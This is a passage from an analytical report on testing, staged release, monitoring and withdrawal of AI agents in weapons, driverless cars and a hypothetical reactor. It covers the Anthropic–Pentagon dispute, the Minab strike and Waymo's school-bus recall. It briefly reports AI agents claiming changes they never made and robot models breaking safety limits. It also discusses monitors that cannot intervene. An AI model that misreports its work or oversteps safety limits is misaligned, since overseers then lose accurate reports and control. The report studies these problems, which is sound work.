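Enemies adapt to a weapon, so its owner needs to update it. The directive therefore requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms with new data. But each update weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Suppose a navy can hold 60 live trials of the ship's gun in six months and retrains its software every month, so that each version gets ten trials. Ten trials without a wrong target show only that the error rate is below about 26 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for 60 trials of one version.

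The navy can add thousands of simulated trials, but the simulator may omit the enemy's latest tactic. Another gap is that only substantial differences require a new senior review, so twelve small updates could together change the gun greatly without any of them needing one. Comparing each version with the one that officials originally approved would prevent this.

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. A navy has good reason to hide the conditions in which its gun fails, because an enemy would exploit them. But outsiders then cannot check the navy's claims the way researchers have checked Waymo's claims about crashes, and the company that built the AI may not learn of the failures either. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses its language model,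 Claude. The government version has a monitor that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. Independent testers with security clearance could help, but the Pentagon has just reduced their number.

### The Minab strike

These procedures largely don't cover software that only suggests targets, though it can affect many more attacks than a single weapon. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

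The cause of the strike has not been established. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outdated intelligence and ignored warnings could have led to the strike without any AI. Over-reliance on AI would also be partly a human failure, since people decide how much to trust a tool and how much time to allow for checking it.

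Palantir responds that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). The US military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the war and also says that people make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

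Those answers do not rule out that the software influenced the decision. A tool that suggests targets affects which places people consider, in what order and with what information. If it presents a building as a military site without showing that the record is ten years old, the person approving the strike may see no reason to object. Automation bias makes an objection even less likely.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average. If checking each target against fresh images took an hour, 42 people would have to work without a break for the whole day. A commander would need to arrange that much checking if software supplied new targets at that speed. The strike rate does not show how long anyone actually spent on each target, because planners may have selected and checked many of them long before the war.

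Human approval works best as a safeguard when the reviewer has information that the software lacks. If both rely on the same outdated database, they can make the same mistake, just as a reactor's AI agent and its automatic shutdown system can both fail if they share a faulty thermometer. For every suggested target, the military could show the reviewer the date of each source, require a recent image, and have a second team check the site against a separately maintained list of schools and hospitals.

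### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The day before the war began, the US government barred federal agencies from using Anthropic's products. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

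In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. According to the court's account of emails in the record, Amodei explained that Claude could not carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He based this on the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit "any lawful use".

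Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and President Trump and Hegseth announced the ban on 27 February.

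The government's main argument is about authority. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that the military needs full access to any model built into its sensitive systems, and that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026) made a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a think tank that supported the government, arguing that it creates uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The Pentagon also argued at first that Anthropic could access its models after delivery, but later accepted that the company could not.

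Each side has won a victory in court. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, according to the company's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair process and had no proper basis for one of the designations. It added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government told an appeals court the ruling did not apply to the other designation.

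On 25 September, that appeals court upheld the other designation. According to Krumins (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the case was still open in November.

Neither ruling establishes whether Claude could control a weapon safely. The government rightly argues that a supplier should not be able to interfere with a weapon during a battle, but Anthropic had no means of doing so. Its refusal resembles a manufacturer's declaration that a machine is unfit for a particular operating domain. The Pentagon may disagree, but an "any lawful use" clause is not evidence that a model is reliable enough. The directive would still require the Pentagon to produce that evidence before fielding an autonomous weapon that used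 Claude or a competitor's model.

### Congress and the Geneva talks

American law mostly requires the Pentagon to report on autonomous weapons rather than limiting them. The defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, and the act for 2025 requires reports until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, a bill from March 2026, would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation. The bill would change little if switching on a drone counted as authorisation, but it would rule out most autonomous attacks on people if a person had to approve each target.

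International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. After three years of work, an expert group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026 (United Nations, 2026 transcript). The member states met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next.

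States at the UN arms conference did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block a decision, and the United States and Russia opposed the proposal. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia said existing law already covers these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a treaty or were open to negotiating one.

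The conference instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Swiss view has some merit, because the group now has a text to write and a deadline, but the states that blocked a treaty in November can also block one in 2028.

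GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working draft, provisionally defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Under that definition, software that suggests a target for a person to approve would probably fall outside the instrument, just as it largely falls outside the American directive.

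## Releasing in stages, monitoring and withdrawing

A regulator, company or armed service approves a machine on evidence gathered before its release. Some faults appear only in use, so the owner should release an agent gradually, watch for early signs of trouble and be ready to withdraw it.

### Four stages for the reactor

In the first stage, the reactor agent runs beside the existing controller. It reads the live instruments and calculates set-points, but the plant does not use them. In the second stage, it recommends set-points and an operator decides whether to enter each one. In the third, it acts alone within narrow limits, and in the fourth it acts alone over the whole range that engineers have tested. The trip, relief valve and run-time monitor stay in place throughout. The thresholds below are only illustrations.

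| Stage | Entry test | Warning measure | Rule for stepping back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running silently | The agent has passed its simulator and hardware tests | Set-points that the monitor would have blocked | Return to simulation after any set-point that could have caused a runaway |
| Advising | Three months of silent running, including a start-up and a shutdown, without a dangerous set-point | How often operators reject the advice, and how often they accept bad advice in drills | Run silently again if an operator enters dangerous advice |
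| Acting within 2 per cent of the existing controller's feed rate | Three months of advice, with an explanation for every rejection | Monitor overrides and temperature peaks each week | Return to advising if the agent sets off the trip or overrides double |
| Acting over the full tested range | Six months within the narrow limits without a dangerous error | The same, plus dangerous errors in each quarter | Return to the narrow limits after two dangerous errors in three months, or one that nobody can explain |

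Silent running has the same weakness as replayed data, because the agent never has to deal with the results of its own commands. Good behaviour at one stage is also limited evidence of good behaviour at the next. Six months of operation within 2 per cent of a familiar feed rate is little guide to how the agent will behave at the edges of the range, so the owner should widen the limits in small steps, with a supervisor present.

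### Why near misses are useful

The owner cannot learn much by waiting for runaways. Suppose a fault makes the agent err ten times a year instead of once. Runaways would become ten times as frequent but would still happen only once in 10,000 years, whereas the trip would have to act about ten times a year. The chance of two or more errors in a given three months would rise from 2.6 per cent to 71 per cent, so the stepping-back rule would probably catch the fault within a quarter. Monitor overrides are even more frequent, and a jump from 20 a month to 40 would be obvious within weeks.

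The rule also gives false alarms. If thirty plants each applied it, chance alone would trigger it about three times a year across all of them. That rate is acceptable when the response is only a temporary return to narrower limits, but the supplier should also track the total across all the plants.

Near misses reveal only dangers that something detects. If residue fouled the monitor's thermometer, the monitor would override the agent less often while the danger grew, so engineers should investigate an unexplained drop in overrides as well as a rise.

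### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers have to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove round the front of it, near children who were getting off, and down the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, NHTSA, 2025). Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it highly likely that there had been other incidents.

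Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a release dated 20 August, which changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The software already had a feature to stop cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and drive the car on to clear the road.

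Waymo identified its first known case through monitoring on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed an extended stop arm. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. An internal committee decided on 30 October to release an urgent fix, and Waymo installed it in steps between 5 and 17 November.

Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded Waymo cars illegally passing them. The school district's letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025), reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five violations came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about software updates, and the district concluded that the updates were not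 working.

That was premature, because all 19 violations came before Waymo finished installing the fix, and some of the cars may not have had it yet. The violations fell between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. These dates also raise a question about Waymo's explanation. The August release did not reach most cars until mid-September, so any violations in the first weeks of term probably had another cause.

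Later violations are better evidence that the fix was not enough. On 1 December, a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped for nearly a minute with its red lights flashing, according to the school police chief in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall the next day, and the company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. The remedy was software that Waymo had already finished installing in November, so the recall did not change how the cars drove.

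School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. One was the 12 January case, in which a car stopped correctly and then accepted wrong advice from a remote worker. The fix addressed the car's own decision to clear the road, so it could not have prevented that error.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the fix was adequate and why incidents continued. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix. The fix therefore did not end the violations, but it may have reduced them, because the faulty release was in wide use for only two months and incidents after the fix had much longer to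 accumulate. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders cannot compare the rates.

Waymo says in its defence that no collisions occurred and that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. In a January statement quoted by Education Week (2026), its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week and do better than human drivers. In November, the company added that it had received no citations since March.

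The lack of collisions is weak evidence because, by the rule of three, 24 passes without a collision are compatible with a collision rate as high as one in eight. The months since March also include the summer holidays, and citations cover only the violations that someone recorded and ticketed.

The comparison with human drivers could be right. School Bus Fleet reports that Austin recorded thousands of violations that school year, the vast majority by human drivers. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car, according to the NTSB. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so a fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had encountered one in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, is unimpressed by the company's claim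 of "material improvement", which he says is easier to achieve from a bad starting point.

### Checking that a fix worked

At 1.5 violations a week, a fleet would commit three in two weeks on average. The chance of seeing none is:

e^(−1.5 × 2) = e^(−3) = 0.05, or 5 per cent

Two weeks without a violation would therefore happen by luck about one time in 20 even if the fix did nothing. If the fix halved the rate, a violation would still occur in those two weeks 78 per cent of the time, so a new violation does not prove that the fix was useless. Austin's cameras apparently recorded no violation between 14 November and 1 December, but that gap of just over two weeks could easily mislead because it included Thanksgiving.

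The count up to mid-January is a little more informative. The district recorded another five violations in what was probably about six weeks of school. At the old rate, the expected number was nine, and the chance of five or fewer was 12 per cent. The rate may have fallen, but these figures are not enough to show that it did.

Waymo would need 20 school weeks without a violation to show that violations in Austin had fallen by 90 per cent, to 0.15 a week. It would need 108 such weeks, or three school years, to show that they had fallen below one per 36-week school year. Counting encounters with school buses in every city would shorten the wait. So would counting smaller errors, such as a car that creeps forward before the stop arm folds and then stops again.

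Engineers can also replay every recorded violation through the new software before releasing it. This shows whether the update corrects the known mistakes, but not whether it introduces new ones. Engineers should track each cause of violations separately, because a drop in software errors could otherwise hide a rise in bad remote advice.

### What an update does to old evidence

A new version of the agent has no operating record, even if thirty plants have completed 30 event-free reactor-years between them with an earlier version.

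Changing one part of a system can make an unchanged part fail. Waymo's feature for giving way to buses was old, and it began to cause violations only when engineers changed the predictions it relied on in the August release. The supplier therefore needs a better reason to keep the old evidence than having changed only one part. It could run both versions on the year's recorded readings from all thirty plants, which are enough for about 16 million set-points. If every set-point is identical, as it might be after a change to the operators' display, the old record is still useful. If one in 1,000 differs, engineers have about 16,000 cases to sort and explain, and the new version will create conditions in use that the recordings don't contain.

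The rest of the safety case needs a check after each update too.

| Evidence | What to do after an update to the agent |
|---|---|
| Trip and relief-valve tests, wiring inspection | Keep them if the update changed neither the equipment nor its connections |
| Hazard analysis | Look for new commands, new uses of a sensor and new kinds of error |
| Simulated scenarios, including every past failure | Repeat them all |
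| Tests with the real controller and network | Repeat them, since the new version may respond more slowly |
| Run-time monitor | Check its assumptions, such as how fast the agent can change the feed |
| Operator drills | Repeat them if the agent's advice or display has changed |
| Count of the agent's errors | Start again from zero |

The recount takes longer the more the owner relies on the agent. An owner who added an extra protection layer needs three error-free reactor-years, which thirty plants can collect in about five weeks. An owner who relied on the agent erring only once in ten years needs another full year of operation from the same plants. If the supplier released a new version every month, each version would accumulate only 2.5 reactor-years, too few for even the weaker claim. Frequent updates are therefore practical only when safety depends mainly on equipment that the updates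 don't change.

The owner also needs a tested procedure for returning to the previous version. Switching in the middle of a batch is risky, because the old version would start without a reliable estimate of how much unreacted feed the vessel holds. The ordinary controller should first take over at a conservative feed rate and finish the batch. The old version can then run without controlling the plant until its estimates match the instrument readings, at which point it can take over. If the update was meant to correct a dangerous fault, going back restores the fault, so the plant should run without the agent until there is a better version.

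### Updating many machines at once

Suppose a bad update causes the agent to make an average of one dangerous error a week at each plant. If all thirty plants install it on the same day, they will have about 30 errors in the first week. If one plant tries it for four weeks first, it will have about four, and there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one will happen before any other plant is exposed.

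A trial at one plant is much less likely to catch a subtler fault. If the update raises the error rate from one a year to three, there is only about a one in five chance of any error at the plant in four weeks, and a single error might not look unusual. The supplier should therefore add plants in groups, choosing early ones that differ in feed, equipment and climate. Even then, a fault may appear only after the rollout is complete. Waymo took almost four weeks to deploy its August release broadly, and the first event it attributes to the release came about a week later.

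When an update corrects a danger, releasing it slowly leaves the machines still waiting for it with the old fault. The owner can reduce that risk by restricting those machines in the meantime. Waymo did something similar in spring 2026, after finding that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads. According to *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026), Waymo tightened the weather limits and updated the maps for all affected vehicles by 20 April, while still developing a permanent remedy.

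### Who hears about incidents

NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the company filed the required report on 28 January, according to NHTSA. The requirement does not cover a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anything. NHTSA's file on the Atlanta incident listed no reports from the manufacturer when the investigation opened, although Waymo's own monitoring was finding such events. A duty to report serious traffic violations as well as crashes would have alerted the agency sooner.

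American chemical plants have a broader duty to investigate. The process-safety rule enforced by OSHA, the federal workplace regulator, covers incidents that could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release of a dangerous chemical, even if nothing escaped. The owner must start investigating within 48 hours. But the rule doesn't require the owner to share its findings with other companies, so operators at the other twenty-nine plants might never hear about a near miss at one of the thirty. A supply contract could require each owner to report dangerous errors to the agent's supplier, and the supplier to warn everyone else.

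Armed forces investigate most weapon incidents themselves, but even when the findings are secret, a navy can still tell every crew that has the same gun about an incident. It should do so quickly and check that the remedy is safe, because the order commanders gave after Patriot first shot down a friendly aircraft in 2003 contributed to a second shootdown within days.

### Who can stop the machines

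Austin's school district could issue tickets but had no power to keep Waymo off the roads. In a November letter, the district demanded that the cars stop operating from 5.20 to 9.30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until Waymo could guarantee that they would obey the law. The district's police chief said in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025) that Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and "respectfully declined to stop operating". Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had stopped or planned to, but did not order it to.

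Waymo had some reason to keep operating. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Peña said that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. If passengers had switched to human-driven cars for eight hours a day, pedestrians might have been in more danger. But Waymo could have chosen a smaller restriction, such as routing cars away from bus stops at those hours. Its interest in the outcome is also a reason to let someone else decide when the evidence is disputed. State regulators can do this where they issue permits, as California did when it suspended Cruise.

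At the reactor, any operator on shift should be able to switch off the agent without permission, and a manager who wants to restart it should have to explain what went wrong. The supplier may also want a way to disable its agent at every plant at once. That would help after a bad update, but an intruder could misuse it.

A ship's captain can switch off an AI-controlled gun that behaves strangely. Withdrawing that type of gun from every ship after a single report is harder to justify, because it could leave the whole fleet open to attack. A navy can decide in advance which failures require every crew to lock the gun, which require tighter limits on when it may fire, and who gives the order.

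## Deciding whether to deploy, restrict or wait

Releasing an agent too early exposes people to its mistakes, while waiting leaves them exposed to the failings of whatever it would have replaced, such as tired drivers or a gun crew too slow to stop a missile. Researchers and officials disagree about which is worse, partly because some are thinking about weapons and others about cars.

### A moratorium on generative AI

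Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who now researches robotics, makes the clearest case for waiting in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025). She would ban generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) from controlling or guiding any weapon until researchers can predict its hallucinations and developers have realistic places to test it. She extends the argument to every system that could injure or kill someone.

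She distinguishes four levels of reasoning, each needed as a situation becomes more uncertain:

- **Skill:** keeping a drone stable in flight.
- **Rules:** following a stored procedure, such as staying inside an area and photographing it.
- **Knowledge:** making a new plan when no rule fits. In 2023 a Russian jet dumped fuel on an American drone and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rule for protecting itself, and its remote crew could not react in time.
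- **Expertise:** judging a case in which facts are missing or may be faked. In 1991 American forces bombed an Iraqi plant with a sign in English calling it a baby milk factory, because they believed it made biological weapons. People still dispute whether it was a legitimate target.

Ordinary automation handles skills and rules well, but war often also demands knowledge and expertise. Cummings argues that generative models only appear to have these, and that hallucinations add to the uncertainty. Human supervisors cannot compensate for these weaknesses, because they have too little time and tend to accept the machine's output. Anthropic also cited unreliability when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare.

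Cummings's figures are out of date because they come from GPT-4, a model from 2023. It made a successful plan without substantial human help in about 12 per cent of attempts. It found a route in 10.3 per cent of tests, or 14.7 per cent when researchers had it visualise the grid. Cummings had a fair reason for choosing a model that was already old, since GPT-4 was the newest one with many published studies of its reasoning.

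Newer agents can plan, as the particle-accelerator and air-handling experiments showed. Robots' spatial skills have improved but are uneven. Most of the models in Fan and colleagues' tabletop tests could do the tasks but often broke safety limits. These tasks differ from the ones GPT-4 was given, so the results are not directly comparable, but spatial planning is no longer "well outside the ability of GenAI". Her point that models struggle with mathematics is even more outdated, since AI has now solved famous open problems.

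Two of her premises still hold. Models can't be trusted to check their own work, as Joo and Kim found when agents reported changes they had never made. And nobody can reliably predict which inputs will cause an error, since even the best models in Kelly and colleagues' test were inconsistent on easy questions.

Cummings attributes some of this unpredictability to neural networks giving different outputs for the same input. A trained network normally gives the same output each time unless the software around it adds randomness, as chatbot software usually does. Removing the randomness would still leave the network unpredictable, because it could mistake a particular truck for a tank every time, and nobody would know beforehand which truck.

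The condition for ending her moratorium also needs defining. If it requires foreseeing every error, no human pilot could meet it. Her own example suggests a more practical standard, which is that engineers need only know which circumstances raise the error rate. If shadows made a car more likely to detect objects that aren't there in tunnels, it could brighten its headlights there.

Extending the ban to all safety-critical systems is harder to justify, because safeguards outside the model can stop its errors from causing harm. A language model that made one dangerous error a year could run the reactor within its target if the trip, the relief valve and an independent monitor were in place, even though nobody could predict the error. But these safeguards can compensate for only so much unreliability. If hallucinations caused one dangerous error a week, the reactor would have a runaway about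 every 1,900 years, which is too often to meet the target.

A year later, in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) called a ban on AI in weapons impractical because the same technology runs household devices and plans aircraft routes. She prefers strict tests on physical ranges and human certification of weapons, because they work too fast for people to supervise. The two papers are compatible if generative AI stays out of weapons until it can pass such tests. She still considers it highly unsuitable for weapons, and her evidence still comes partly from GPT-4.

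Her best argument for physical tests is that developers had not anticipated the two most common kinds of driverless crash in California in 2023. In half of the crashes, the car may have braked for an object that wasn't there and been hit from behind. In a third, the car responded badly to other people's unexpected actions. The first figure is doubtful, because a car can also be hit from behind after braking for a good reason. Her 2025 paper implies that nonexistent objects caused only about a fifth of crashes.

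### Pressure to accept more risk

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) call for military AI to meet the kind of risk limits that already apply to other dangerous systems, but they do not propose a ban. They argue that talk of an arms race with China is weakening those limits.

Khlaaf and Myers West draw on the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped build the atomic bomb and later studied how safe nuclear power should be. Starr thought that engineers in a democracy should estimate a risk and leave the public's representatives to decide whether to accept it. He suggested an upper limit of one death a year per 10,000 people for nuclear power. Khlaaf and Myers West see no reason to drop such limits for AI if the United States could keep them during a nuclear arms race.

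Critics accuse AI companies of setting their own limits and using the terms of safety engineering without following its practices. A safety case should show that a system meets a limit already set for a particular use, but under its framework, Google DeepMind uses a safety case to help set the limit. In computer security, "red-teaming" means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation detects and responds to it. AI companies use the word for probing a model for harmful outputs, whatever the model will be used for.

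A model's score on general tests, such as puzzles, reveals little about how well it identifies targets. Aviation regulators, by comparison, certify specific aircraft designs. Khlaaf and Myers West describe Israeli software that estimated how many civilians were near a target from mobile-phone data. It made no allowance for phones that were switched off or for children who had none, a mistake that no general test of a model would reveal.

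Events since then support their warning about pressure. In January 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War (2026), issued a strategy for "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". In it, Hegseth tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. In a speech that month, he listed test and evaluation among the barriers to remove, according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He also created a team that can waive requirements not set by law. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the plan measures success by the speed of adoption instead of reliability.

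The complaint about vocabulary is weaker, because a company can misuse the term "safety case" and still have good safeguards, and Khlaaf and Myers West do not measure how much more risk anyone has accepted. A commander choosing between software and an exhausted analyst needs to know which makes more mistakes, so comparing military AI with human performance is still useful. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a yardstick because AI fails in different ways, which is a good reason not to rely on the comparison alone.

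### The cost of waiting for better cars

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves at RAND modeled what happens if regulators wait for self-driving cars to be nearly perfect. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the model's scenarios for the United States.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10 per cent safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
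| Later improvement | About 90 per cent safer by 2035 | Little left to gain |
| Time until they do 80 per cent of driving | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The first automated cars save few lives. If cars 10 per cent safer than average had done 5 per cent of the driving in 2016, they would have prevented about 185 of that year's 37,000 deaths. Most of the 1.1 million lives are saved in later decades, when automated cars are both common and much safer. Waiting leads to more deaths in the model because it postpones those decades.

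In their full report, *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves tried 500 sets of assumptions and found that waiting to deploy self-driving cars never saved more lives in the long term than deploying them sooner. At best, waiting saved about as many, and only if the cars improved quickly without widespread use. They thought this implausible because they expected cars to learn mainly from miles on the road.

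Waymo achieved its safety record with only a few thousand vehicles, which suggests that a small, closely watched fleet can provide much of the learning that, in the model, comes from mass sales. Waymo did need public roads, so its experience doesn't support keeping cars in simulators.

The model also assumes that someone can tell when a car is 10 per cent safer. Showing that a car's death rate is 10 per cent lower would take about 50 billion miles of driving, by the method in RAND's earlier report. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell whether a car was safer than a human driver. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of a company developing driverless vehicles, and said that he and his employers had no influence on the work.

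Zipper (2026) points out in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that convenient cars will encourage people to travel more. If automated cars crash 20 per cent less often per mile but total driving grows by 30 per cent, there are 4 per cent more crashes (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). A 10 per cent safety gain would disappear if driving grew by 11 per cent. This objection is weaker for a much safer car. Even after the harshest corrections, Waymo's record shows a 66 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes, so driving could almost triple before those crashes increased.

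Zipper adds that speed limiters, protected bike lanes and traffic cameras would save lives sooner and more cheaply. Cities can both adopt these measures and allow driverless taxis. He worries that politicians will use the promise of safe cars as an excuse to put off unpopular changes to roads.

Total deaths may also be the wrong measure. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines that automation cuts American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all the dead are children on marked crosswalks, hit by speeding cars that ran red lights. Few people would accept this. He proposes that a car meet several minimum requirements, such as not increasing the danger to any group and not driving recklessly, and that good results on one should not make up for failing another. Once a car meets them all, he sees no reason to wait for perfection.

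Koopman and Kalra therefore disagree less than they appear to. Kalra thought the right time to deploy was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect", because a public backlash after one crash could halt the industry. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024, 14 months after the dragging accident.

### Rivals and precision

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a 2021 chapter by the US government commission NSCAI, sets out the military case against a ban. The commission argued that Russia and China would probably sign a treaty and ignore it, so a ban would mostly restrain countries that obey the law. Nobody could verify compliance without inspecting the code inside other countries' weapons, which few governments would allow.

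The commission argued on humanitarian grounds that better recognition software could reduce accidental attacks, whose leading cause is misidentified targets. It also opposed requiring human approval for every step of an attack, since commanders might respond by using unguided weapons that kill more civilians.

Precision helps only if the weapon is aimed at the right target. A missile that lands within a metre of an outdated location still kills whoever is there now. Precision may also lead armies to attack more often. If each attack harms half as many civilians but an army makes three times as many attacks, civilian harm rises by half.

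The argument about rivals is a better reason to reject an unenforceable treaty than to skip tests. A country can test its own weapons without inspecting anyone else's, and it gains no advantage from a weapon that shoots down friendly aircraft. The commission itself warned that competition could push countries to field untested systems, and that fast automated weapons leave less time to stop a conflict from escalating. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, adds that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence by making countries less confident that they could strike back after an attack.

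The commission trusted the United States to field such weapons safely because the Pentagon had rigorous procedures for testing them. Since then, Hegseth has halved the independent testing office, so anyone who uses the commission's argument today has to show that the remaining checks are adequate. Those checks matter more as AI moves beyond air defence because, as ARI points out, engineers could trace why the older systems failed, while trained models are hard to predict outside the conditions they learned from. Outside limits also look unlikely, as CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* notes that President Trump's 2025 security strategy promises American dominance in these weapons.

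### Where the sides disagree

Much of the dispute depends on what people mean by predictable errors. Kalra and Groves need to predict only a fleet's average rate of harm, which can be fairly stable on familiar streets. Cummings wants to know which conditions make errors likely, because an enemy will seek out those conditions and any average measured earlier will no longer apply.

Independent protection can make prediction less important, as it does in the reactor. Cars and weapons have less of this protection, since a crude emergency brake misses some dangers on the road and nothing can recall a shell after the gun has fired.

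People can sometimes stop an error before it kills anyone, or withdraw a faulty machine before it kills again. Kalra and Groves's case for early deployment relies on correcting cars as they gain experience. Waiting to correct mistakes until after deployment is harder to accept when a single one could kill hundreds of people or start a war.

The decision also depends on what would be used in the agent's place. Delaying a self-driving taxi that is safer than human drivers keeps passengers at greater risk. The reactor already has a controller that works, so its owner loses some efficiency by waiting but has no safety reason to hurry.

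### A decision table

These considerations suggest the following order of decisions. An owner or regulator starts at the top and takes the first row that fits.

| Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|
| Independent safeguards keep harm below the limit, even at the highest error rate consistent with the tests | Deploy in stages, within the tested range |
| Safeguards are incomplete, but a record from the same use shows less harm than the alternative, and no group faces much more danger | Deploy where the record applies |
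| There is no such record, but the owner can keep people away or confine the machine to a narrow task | Restrict it to those conditions |
| None of these is true | Wait, and state what evidence would end the wait |

The next table applies this to the four kinds of machine, with the weapons split in two because the answers differ so much.

| Machine | Predictable errors? | Independent protection? | Time to prevent harm | Alternative | Decision |
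|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi with a record like Waymo's | The average rate, in some cities | Partial | Often less than a second | Human drivers | Deploy in those cities; gather new evidence for freeways and snow |
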